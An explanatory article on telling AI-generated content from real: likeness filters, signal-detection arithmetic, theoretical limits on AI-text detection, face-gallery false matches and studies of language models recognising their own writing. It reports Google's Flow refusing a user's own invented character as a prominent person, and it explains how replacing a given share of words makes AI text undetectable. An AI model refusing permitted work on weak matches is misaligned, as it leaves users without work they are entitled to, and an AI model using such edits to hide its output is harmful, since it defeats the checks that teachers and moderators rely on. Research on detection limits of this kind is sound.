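# Whether language models can tell their own creations from real people

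## Two questions: who made it, and whom does it show

Generative AI systems can write text and make photorealistic pictures and videos, including of people who do not exist. In *Critical Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes creating a character in Flow, the company's video tool. The user reports that less than 24 hours later, Flow treated the character as a prominent person and would not make any more videos with it, and that they cancelled their paid subscription.

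A refusal like this mixes up two questions. The question of origin is whether an AI system, rather than a camera or a human author, made the item. The question of likeness is whether the item shows a particular real person whom others could identify by face, voice or some other feature. All four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Shows an identifiable real person | Shows nobody in particular |
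|---|---|---|
| **AI-made** | A deepfake of a prime minister | The Flow user's character |
| **Not AI-made** | A press photograph of the same prime minister | A face that a painter made up |

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, video or recording of a real person. An invented character is a realistic AI-made person who is meant to depict nobody in particular. A flawless test for AI origin would return the same answer for both. The Flow user's natural defence ("your own tool made this yesterday") therefore does not settle whether the output shows a real person, since it would be just as true if the user had generated a senator in the same tool on the same day. A flawless face matcher would match both the press photograph and the deepfake to the same person, so it could not show which one was AI-made.

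Likeness is also a matter of degree. In another forum post, *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a user gave Gemini, Google's chatbot, a picture made with Gemini a few hours earlier and asked whether it recognised the person. Gemini replied that the character had a similar face shape and eye set to the actress but was not her. That seems a fair answer, though a stricter judge could refuse the same picture.

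A correct match also doesn't prove misuse. *Google Veo 3.1*, a post about Google's video model, describes how its writer made a promotional video from photographs of himself, then had a second one refused on policy grounds. The error message gave no reason, so something other than his face may have caused the refusal. But the case still belongs with the deepfake in the table's upper left cell, because the two differ only in consent, which can't be determined by looking at the face.

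### How chatbots produce text and pictures

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model gives each candidate a probability, the software picks one with some randomness, and the process repeats with the longer sentence. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce different answers.

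The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little. OpenAI says the weights hold patterns and no copies of the training data, although it also removes duplicates from that data to reduce the risk of repeating it. Writing an answer does not change the weights, so when a model reads an essay it wrote yesterday, its weights hold no trace of having written it. OpenAI increasingly trains on synthetic data, including material its own models generate. A later model could pick up an earlier one's style that way, but it would not acquire a list of what the earlier one wrote.

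Generating a picture usually involves a second model. When a user of OpenAI's developer interface asks for an image, the chat model determines whether to call the image tool and rewrites the request before passing it on. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the chat model adds that both animals should look cute and friendly. A separate image model, which has learned how pixels relate to one another and to captions, then produces the picture. The same tool can edit an uploaded picture, so origin also has borderline cases, such as a photograph with an AI-made background.

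xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, divides the work in the same way. The arrangement is not universal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the chat model itself. So "did you make this picture?" can mean different things for different chatbots, and where the work is divided, the honest answer from a chat model would be that it wrote the instructions and another model made the picture.

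A person asked whether they wrote something could try to remember, but a language model normally has no such memory. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means that the programmer must send the whole conversation so far with each request and the model reads it afresh. Programmers can also insert replies that Claude never wrote and label them as Claude's. A transcript that attributes a sentence to the model is therefore weak evidence that the model wrote it.

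Some services do keep earlier conversations. Anthropic is testing message threads that hold a conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. ChatGPT has a longer-lasting memory feature, which OpenAI says can draw on past chats, saved memories and stored files but doesn't retain every detail. This helps users who ask about their own earlier work, but not a teacher who pastes in a student's essay, because any chat in which ChatGPT wrote that essay would be in the student's account. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT cannot reliably determine whether text is AI-generated or whether ChatGPT itself wrote it, and that it may make up an answer.

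### Recognising, detecting, attributing and tracing

Without a memory, a model has to judge from the item itself, and researchers have set it several different tasks under similar names.

- **Self-recognition** is a model's ability to tell its own output from output by people or by other models. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) defines it for text as the capacity of a language model to identify what it has generated.
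- **Detection** is deciding whether an item is AI-made at all, whoever made it.
- **Attribution** is deciding which model made it.
- **Provenance** is the item's history: what made it, from which inputs, and how anyone changed it afterwards.

If a test mixes a model's own essays only with essays by people, the model could score well by answering "mine" to whatever looks machine-written. This is detection, and it requires no sense of the model's own style. To distinguish detection from self-recognition, the test must also include essays by other models.

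The baseline score also depends on the question. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text and which of ten models had written it. If each of the ten wrote an equal share of the texts, a model that always denies authorship is right on 90% of the yes-or-no questions, while random guessing is right on 10% of the ten-way questions. The study uses these two figures as its baselines, so a 90% score on the yes-or-no questions doesn't show that a model can recognize its own text.

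Provenance differs from the other three because the evidence doesn't have to be visible in the item. For the Flow character, it would help to know that the tool generated it and that no one uploaded a reference image, which is a picture of a person for the generator to reproduce. Watermarks and providers' logs are meant to preserve some of this history. Even a full history leaves some doubt, because a generator can produce a famous face from a name or by accident.

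A **false AI verdict** is a judgment that a real photograph or a human-written text was made by AI. A **false likeness match** is a judgment that an invented character is a particular real person, or a real person at all. Systems can also make the opposite errors, such as accepting a deepfake as a real photograph or failing to filter out the face of someone they should have protected.

### Sensitivity, criterion and AUROC

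A detector can rarely mislabel real items as AI-made because it distinguishes the two well, or only because it seldom answers "AI". Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, measures the ability to distinguish items separately from the tendency to give a particular answer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an example that is easy to adapt to portraits.

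A hypothetical detector gives every portrait a suspicion score. Real photographs average 0 and AI-made portraits average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The detector labels a portrait "AI" if its score exceeds 0.5. With this threshold, it flags 93.3% of the AI-made portraits (the hit rate) and 30.9% of the real photographs (the false-alarm rate).

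The next step turns each rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that share of a bell curve. Here z is 1.5 for the hits and −0.5 for the false alarms. Two formulas follow:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0
- Response criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × [1.5 + (−0.5)] = −0.5

Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and zero means that the detector cannot tell the groups apart. The criterion shows which answer the detector leans towards. Zero is even-handed, a negative value leans towards "AI" and a positive one towards "real". Moving the threshold changes the criterion and leaves sensitivity where it was:

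| Answers "AI" above | AI-made portraits flagged | Real photographs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. Google's *Classification*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, describes the area under it as the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For the imaginary detector, that chance is 0.92, whichever threshold its owner chooses from the table. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

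d′ is independent of the threshold only if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to test this assumption. AUROC requires either graded scores or a similar assumption in their place.

None of the three numbers reflects how common AI-made items are. If the even-handed detector in the middle row were given 1,000 portraits, only 10 of them AI-made, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 157 real photographs. About 95% of the portraits it flagged would therefore be real.

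One score is not enough to compare real detectors. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested people and vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, on the same portraits. Adults in their twenties scored 88.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%, with real and AI-made portraits weighted equally. But the model's d′ was 3.41, compared with 2.33 for the young adults, after a standard correction that stops perfect scores from making d′ infinite. Its criterion was −0.97, while theirs was close to zero. The model caught every AI-made portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI.

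### Who bears the cost of each error

Wrongly judging a genuine item to be AI-made can harm the person who made it or appears in it. For text, that person is often a student. OpenAI gives this as its reason for distrusting AI detectors. Its research did not find them reliable enough, given that educators might use them to make judgments with lasting consequences. For pictures, the person may be a witness whose genuine photograph an editor rejects. Neither the student nor the witness can easily prove that a machine was not involved.

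False likeness matches cause harm in two ways. When a filter mistakes an invented character for a celebrity, the character's creator loses work and paid credits, as the Flow users complain. Human viewers are deceived if they take an invented face for a real person, and Kim and colleagues note that AI-generated faces already populate fake social-media profiles at scale. Missed matches also harm people, above all the real person in a deepfake that a filter failed to stop.

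The same arithmetic applies to a likeness filter, which detects real people instead of AI output. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Google's course gives the example of an email filter, which should let some spam through rather than lose a business-critical message. By that reasoning, a school should demand strong evidence before it accuses anyone.

A video platform has a reason to lean toward refusing, because it would share the blame for a deepfake of a politician, while refusing an invented character mostly hurts the customer. Users could fairly ask for a different threshold, but with the same filter, a threshold that blocks fewer invented characters will also let more deepfakes through. Reducing both errors at once requires a filter that better distinguishes real people from invented characters, or evidence from outside the picture.

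## What theory says about telling generated content from real content

A detector's maximum accuracy depends on how much AI output differs from human work. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines two lotteries over every possible essay. In one, an essay's chance of being drawn is the probability that a person would write it, and in the other, it is the probability that an AI system would. The detector's task is to guess which lottery a given essay came from.

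The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case those of human and AI-made essays. It is half the sum, over all possible essays, of the gap between each essay's two probabilities. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no essay can come from both. Whatever method a detector uses, the share of AI-made essays it flags can exceed the share of human essays it flags by at most the TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 5% of human essays can flag at most 25% of AI-made ones.

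### A ceiling on every detector

Because this limit holds at every threshold, it also caps AUROC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible error rate on an even mix | Highest possible hit rate at 1% false alarms |
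|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI-made and human essays is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.875. At that distance, a school that tolerates 1% false alarms would miss about half of the AI-made essays even with the best possible detector. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of them at the same false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

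The best AUROC reaches the ceiling only for some pairs of lotteries. The two bell curves in the previous section's example, with a d′ of 2, have a TV of 0.68. That puts the ceiling at 0.95, but the best AUROC for those curves is 0.92.

The argument doesn't depend on the items being essays. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) covers the extreme case for images, where a generator's output has exactly the same distribution as real photographs and no detector can beat always guessing the more common kind. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives the limit for video and adds that later processing of the footage can never lower the best possible error. Compression, for example, can't add evidence of a video's origin, though it may hide some.

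### More text from the same source

Sadasivan and colleagues' result is relevant to many judgments about a single text, but a moderator who suspects that a social-media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) based their reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, on this kind of case. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the collection grows, as long as TV for a single post is above zero.

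Suppose a certain phrase appears in 55% of AI-made posts and 45% of human ones, and the posts differ in no other way. For a single post, TV is 0.1 and the best guess is wrong 45% of the time. Out of 100 posts, an AI account would use the phrase in about 55 and a human account in about 45, each with a standard deviation of about 5. This gives a d′ of about 2 and an error rate of about 16%. With 400 posts, the error rate falls to about 2%.

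By Chakraborty and colleagues' general formula, reaching an AUROC of ε takes on the order of (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)) samples, where δ is the total variation distance (TV) for one sample. Halving δ therefore requires about four times as many samples.

This doesn't contradict the ceiling. TV in Sadasivan and colleagues' formula covers all the text the detector is given, and in the example it is 0.1 for one post but about 0.96 for 400. The pessimistic reading fits a teacher with one short essay, and the optimistic one fits a moderator with a long posting history. A long essay falls in between, because its sentences share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent samples and found that dependence raises the number of samples needed for detection. Schnell adds that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it may not reduce the error to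 zero. If a model's writing differed from a person's only in the opening sentence, another ten pages would not help.

In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed the bell curves of the previous section, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so training on pairs probably helped in some other way too.

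*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested a score based on how predictable a text is to a language model. At a 5% false positive rate, the score detected 36.3% of 200-token AI-generated texts but only 3.7% of 10-token ones, worse than flagging 5% of texts at random.

The same mathematics applies to attribution, with a second model's output in place of human writing. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a test for deciding which of two known models produced a text. Both of its error rates fall exponentially as the text gets longer, and for some pairs of models no test can do fundamentally better. The test uses the probabilities the models assign to each token. Whether a chatbot does anything similar when it only reads a text and answers "mine" has to be tested by experiment.

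### Edited text and unfamiliar writers

These results assume that each text comes wholly from one source. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) considers machine text that is partly human-like and finds that longer samples still improve detection, though more slowly. Its error bound depends on the square of the share that is not human-like, so if half of the text is human-like, a detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee.

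An editor can do more damage by choosing replacement words that cancel the evidence in the rest of the text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) finds the exact share of words such an editor must replace to make detection impossible. The share depends on how much more likely the model is to choose a word than the human writer whose style is closest to the model's, measured at the word and context where that ratio is largest. If the largest ratio is 2, replacing half of the words in the right way makes the text indistinguishable from that writer's own, at any length. If it is 1.25, replacing 20% is enough. When the editor replaces less than the required share, the paper gives a test whose error rates approach zero as the text gets longer.

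Their proof assumes that each word depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and their test requires information that no real detector has, namely all the human styles and the amount of editing. But the proof suggested a practical fix, which is to limit how much any single token can count as evidence of a human author. When the researchers tested this on AI-made text with 20% replaced by human passages at random positions, the limit raised the detection rate of Binoculars, an existing detector, by 27 percentage points at a target of 5% false positives.

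Human writers also differ from one another, so no single distribution describes them all. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that receives one document from a student whose usual style it does not know. Suppose that for 10% of students, the total variation distance (TV) between their writing and an AI system's output is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI-made essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, because the two rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. That is at least 7.5% of all students' honest essays, or about 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one. If the university limits the false-alarm rate to 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-made essays.

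Garland chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Garland is right that a better detector could not avoid the trade-off for a document of a given length. Longer documents could, because Li and colleagues' result has the errors vanish as length grows, even with many human styles, so long as no student writes too much like the model. The university could also seek other evidence, such as drafts or an oral defence, as Garland recommends.

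### The missing distance

Applying any of this to a particular model requires knowing its TV from human work, which can't be calculated directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models have a smaller TV, and argued from this that detection will get harder. They tested the assumption in two simplified settings. For artificial sequences of three tokens, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger neural networks came closer to the source they had learned from. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups in its output with those in ordinary web text. Larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to the web text.

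This is weak evidence about current chatbots. Grouping the tokens hides any difference within a group, so the GPT-2 figures can only understate the true distance. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text, while companies train chatbots further to give helpful answers. A more capable chatbot could therefore sound less like the average person than a weaker one does.

If a detector is right with probability a on an even mix of real and generated content, TV must be at least 2a − 1. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% in Kim and colleagues' portrait test, so the TV between that test's real and generated portraits is about 0.77 or more, allowing for sampling error. A detector's failure sets no upper limit on TV, because a better detector may exist. Even an exact TV would give only the accuracy of the best possible detector, one with perfect knowledge of both distributions. It would not show how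 close any actual chatbot comes to that accuracy.

### Searching for a face in a gallery

A flaw in the pixels may show that a portrait is AI-made, but the portrait alone can't show whether a real person has that face. A likeness filter therefore has to compare the face with a gallery, which is a stored collection of known people's faces.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how face recognisers usually work. A recogniser turns each picture into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold that the system's owner chose, the recogniser treats the two faces as the same person. The false match rate, f, is the share of comparisons between different people that pass the threshold.

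A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N comparisons in a gallery avoid one with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses this formula for searches and notes that it is close to N × f when that product is small.

| Faces in the gallery | f = 1 in a million | f = 1 in 100 million |
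|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 12,000,000 | 99.999% | 11.3% |

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID. That is excellent for a phone that checks a face against its owner's, but a filter with the same rate and a gallery of a million people would falsely match nearly two thirds of invented characters. A filter that protected only 10,000 celebrities would produce far fewer false matches than one that protected everybody.

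A filter's owner can lower f by raising the threshold, but the filter will then miss more real people. As recognisers have improved, raising the threshold has come to miss fewer than it used to. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. The algorithms found him from pictures taken in shadow and in full profile, among others, although a few photographs still produced a weak match or none.

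Some filters might also use more than the top score. A search always returns a closest candidate, even if the right person isn't in the gallery, as should normally be the case for an invented character. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) checks how highly the candidate's other photographs rank in the same search. If the match is true, several of them should rank near the top, while a chance resemblance might depend on a single photograph. A classifier trained on these rankings gave usable results with four recognisers, including on blurred and low-resolution pictures.

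### How well the formula fits real searches

Most search algorithms compare the new face with each stored one in turn, as the formula assumes. NIST warns that a significant minority do not, and that some adjust their scores so that the number of stored faces doesn't affect the false-positive rate. The 63% figure would be wrong for a filter that used such an adjustment.

The comparisons are also not fully independent, because they all involve the same new face, and an ordinary-looking face may resemble many more people than an unusual one does. Suppose that half of all invented characters look ordinary and have a false match rate of two in a million, while the other half look unusual and have a rate of zero. The average rate is still one in a million. In a gallery of a million people, the ordinary-looking characters would average two false matches each, but only about 43% of all characters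 would have any.

The makeup of the gallery also matters. Grother reports that one recogniser, comparing men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold, had a false match rate of about 1 in 24,000 between men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 between men born in Ghana. If a gallery held 1,000 such men from one country, then by the formula a new face from that country would have a 4% chance of a false match for Poland and a 48% chance for Ghana. This threshold is much looser than one in a million, but the example shows how a filter with one global setting could refuse some creators' characters far more often than others'.

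NIST accounts for such differences by giving each pair of groups its own false match rate. To get the expected number of false matches for a new face, it multiplies the size of each group in the gallery by that group's rate against the new face, then adds the results. This still leaves out family resemblance. In Grother's 12-million-person gallery, some high scores between supposedly different people come from twins and siblings, and others from mistakes in which one person appears under two identities. Poor pictures can also raise the rate. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a different person. A small face in the background of a generated video could have the same problem.

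### Generated faces that resemble real people

Generators learn from photographs of real people, so the faces they invent are not random draws from humanity either. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) examined collections of generated faces that researchers use to train face recognisers. A recogniser judged almost every generated image to show the same person as some picture in the generator's training data. This looks like evidence that generators copy people on a huge scale.

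Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) showed in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* that this method cannot support that conclusion. They used five face recognisers, at a nominal false match rate of 0.1%, to compare nine collections of generated faces with several collections of real ones. At least 99.9% of the generated faces matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace, a set of photographs of 10,572 people, even when the generator had not been trained on that set.

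The search formula predicts nearly the same thing. With f = 0.001 and 10,572 people, a face that copies nobody should have about ten false matches, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 10,000.

But the formula fails badly on CelebA, another set of photographs, which has almost as many people (10,177). One recogniser matched between 0.2% and 1.6% of the generated faces in each collection to someone in CelebA, while another matched more than 97%. The researchers had set both recognisers' match thresholds on a separate set of real photographs. A false match rate measured on one set of faces may therefore not hold for another, especially when one of the two faces being compared is generated.

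Borsukiewicz and colleagues proposed a fairer comparison, between how closely each generated face resembles its nearest real person and how closely real people resemble their nearest lookalikes. Their score is an AUROC expressed as a percentage, which is the chance that a generated face has a closer match than a real person does. A score of 50 means that generated faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other.

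On this measure, most of the collections showed no excess resemblance. Three scored above 50 when compared with real faces used to make them: IDNet with 57.1, SFace2 with 68.5 and CemiFace with 93.3. In CemiFace, 5 of the 55 images of each supposedly invented person were copies of real photographs. Removing the copies lowered the score only to 89, so the remaining generated images were also too close to real people. More typically, a generated face's ten nearest photographs showed six to eight different people, which suggests a blend of many faces or an ordinary chance resemblance.

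*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, describes a similar dispute over a generator called Vec2Face. Its makers reported that 0.4% of its faces overlapped with real people and discarded those faces, while another study concluded that the generator failed to create any new identities. Given the work on false matches, such a broad conclusion needs a comparison with how often unrelated real people match.

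Such a comparison requires the generator's training data, which companies often keep secret. The Flow user's character may have resembled a prominent person by chance, or the generator may have reproduced features of someone in its training data. Even if a face matcher did cause the refusal, determining which of these happened would require Google's gallery of reference faces, its matching threshold, and the photographs used to train the generator.

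## Experiments that ask models to recognise their own text

Some studies have found that language models recognise their own writing well above chance, while others have found that they do little better than guessing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a paper on how well models describe their own behaviour, still calls the question contested. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies asked models to do.

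### Choosing between two texts

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a small Meta model, Llama 2, summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one of the same article by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked every question twice with the order swapped and averaged the model's confidence.

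GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all scored above 50% at recognising their own summaries, and GPT-4 scored highest, at 73.5%. Human summaries were the easiest for all three to rule out. Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the two OpenAI models, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. Part of the models' success may therefore come from telling human text from machine text, rather than from recognising their own.

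When the models saw only one summary and had to answer yes or no, their scores fell. GPT-4's average confidence that it had written a summary was about 0.04 for its own summaries, 0.01 for human ones and 0.20 for Llama 2's. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, average confidence was above 0.7 whoever had written the summary.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples with the right answers. After 500 examples, both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The summaries must already have differed enough to tell apart, but the models had not been able to identify which style was theirs.

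Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery investigated where such knowledge might come from by comparing two versions of Llama 3 8B, another small Meta model. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the chat version was trained further as an assistant. When the texts were the same length, the chat version picked its own text over a human one in roughly 66% to 73% of pairs, and the base version did no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the chat version became familiar with its own writing during the assistant training.

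A control experiment in the same study weakens this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, had to pick the AI-written text in each pair. It did about as well as Llama or better on three of the four datasets, so general knowledge of human and machine writing might be enough for this task. Equalising the lengths of the texts also removed most of Llama's ability to tell its own text from other models' text.

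When shown one text at a time, the chat version gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one in 58% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset. This measure compares two probabilities, so a model can do well on it while answering "no" to both texts. The chat version answered "no" to every text unless the researchers told it that it might be the author. Its explanations were no help, because it gave nearly the same reasons for saying it had written one summary as for saying it had not written another, although it had written neither.

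In another common test, the model continues the opening of a human text and later has to tell its continuation from the original author's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first results, from 2024, as mixed but clearly above chance for some models. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the same test in a benchmark of 15 abilities. The alternative author is always a person, so this test too may measure only detection of machine-written text.

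### Picking the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to write security questions for themselves, like those a bank uses to check a caller's identity. One model asked for an invented entity with three unique attributes, and another asked how often the letter "e" occurs in a sentence. All ten models then answered the questions without being told the questions' purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, then had each model try to pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates, across more than 45,000 trials in total.

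Some models scored above chance and others well below it. A model that can't distinguish between two answers should score 50%, so a much lower score means that it can distinguish them but picks the wrong one as its own. The weaker models repeatedly picked the stronger models' answers, while the stronger models picked their own. When Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written, the overall pattern stayed the same. A strong model could therefore appear to recognise its own text only because it had written the better answer.

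Some models were more than 90% accurate on a few questions, usually because of a giveaway such as a refusal, unusual formatting or a stock opening (Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user). No question had more than five of the ten models scoring above 70%, and models did no better on their own questions than on other models'.

With computer code, length can have the same effect as quality. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five commercial models solve Python exercises. GPT-5 picked its own solution over one from xAI's Grok 4 Fast in 81.9% of pairs, but always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.9% against DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions were usually shorter than its own, and 31.5% against GPT-5, whose solutions were usually longer. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own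 solution was the longer one.

The researchers then stripped the comments, documentation and type hints from the code and gave the variables neutral names. Ten of the twelve results they re-tested fell to about chance. But a simple classifier they had trained on the code still identified the author well above chance for most pairs, so the code still contained evidence that the untrained models did not use.

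### One text and ten possible authors

A model shown a single text cannot just choose the better of two answers. *Know Thyself?* tested ten models from eight companies this way. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. All ten models then judged all 1,000 texts at each length.

In the yes-or-no task, none of the ten models scored above 90%, the score a model would get by always answering "no". The average was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones.

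The researchers found the drop counterintuitive, because longer texts should contain more clues. But accuracy in this task depends heavily on how often a model answers "yes". A model that ignores the text and claims a random share *p* of them is right with probability 0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), or 0.9 − 0.8*p*:

| Share of texts claimed at random | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 10% | 82% |
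| 22% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% |
| All | 10% |

Ten such models would score the same two averages if they claimed to have written about 10% of the short texts and 22% of the long ones. The drop is therefore not evidence that long texts are harder to recognise, since the models may only have claimed a larger share of them.

Four of the models, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, almost never claimed a text. In one example of GPT-5's written reasoning, it leaned towards "no" because it did not want to claim authorship without being certain. This caution would be sound for a model that knew only one text in ten was its own. "Yes" would then be the better guess only if the model was more than nine times as likely to produce the text as the other nine models were on average. A model could therefore notice a real resemblance and still be right to answer "no". Its denials show that it needs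 strong evidence to claim a text, but not how well it can tell its own texts from others. The researchers add that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to claim authorship, to avoid an appearance of self-consciousness.

Other models claimed far too many texts as their own. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, claimed nearly half of all the texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed few short texts but most of the long ones. The lowest accuracy on long texts was 11.4%, which a model can get only by claiming at least 87% of the other models' texts. GLM-4.5 may also have been confused about its identity. When asked "Who are you?" ten times, it said five times that it was Claude, while each of the other models named its own family every time.

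In the ten-way task, each model chose a text's author from a list of all ten models. Overall accuracy was 10.3% at one text length and 10.9% at the other, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The guesses strongly favoured GPT and Claude models, which were named 94% of the time at 100 words and 97.7% at 500 words but had written only 40% of the texts. This bias alone doesn't explain the low accuracy, because a model that named only GPT and Claude models could still have scored about 40% by correctly attributing the texts they wrote.

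Only four or five of the models ever named themselves as the writer. GPT-4.1 always picked itself when it was the author, but this is weak evidence that it recognised its own writing, because models picked GPT-4.1 disproportionately often regardless of who wrote the text.

The reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM suggests why. They often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier models that write well, and took "flash" or "mini" in a name as a sign of a less capable author. GPT-5 had not learned its own name during training and in one case dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet. In another, it attributed a text to Claude because the text contained "not merely", a phrase Claude supposedly uses often. The text was written by Gemini, which used the phrase more than any other model.

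GPT-5 had identified a real habit but attributed it to the wrong author. Barkhordar and Thapa found the same pattern with code. For two pairs of authors, every model they tested did worse than chance at matching solutions to authors.

Telling the models in advance that the text came from one of the ten candidates barely helped. In a small trial, asking them to name only the family of the model that wrote the text didn't help much either.

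### Why the studies disagree

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models with several of these designs on the same texts, including summaries, chat answers and code. When models judged one text at a time, the scoring gave their own writing and other models' writing equal weight, so always answering "no" scored 50% instead of 90%.

Accuracy was higher in pairs, but it also varied more. Models approached perfect scores against weaker authors and fell below chance against stronger ones. In pairs, how often a model judged its own text to be better predicted 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised that text, depending on the kind of text. St. Amand and colleagues then estimated how each model would do against an author with an equal rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes:

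| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of 23 configurations | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Some ability remains after this adjustment, though not much for single texts. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers did not control for length, and two models with the same overall rating can differ in quality on a particular kind of text. For single pieces of code, Barkhordar and Thapa found a similar range of 49% to 58%, again weighting a model's own work and that of others equally.

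The format of the conversation also matters. When the researchers put the texts into the transcript as the model's own earlier replies, the average for single texts fell to 51.6%, so labelling the texts this way did not help the models identify the real author.

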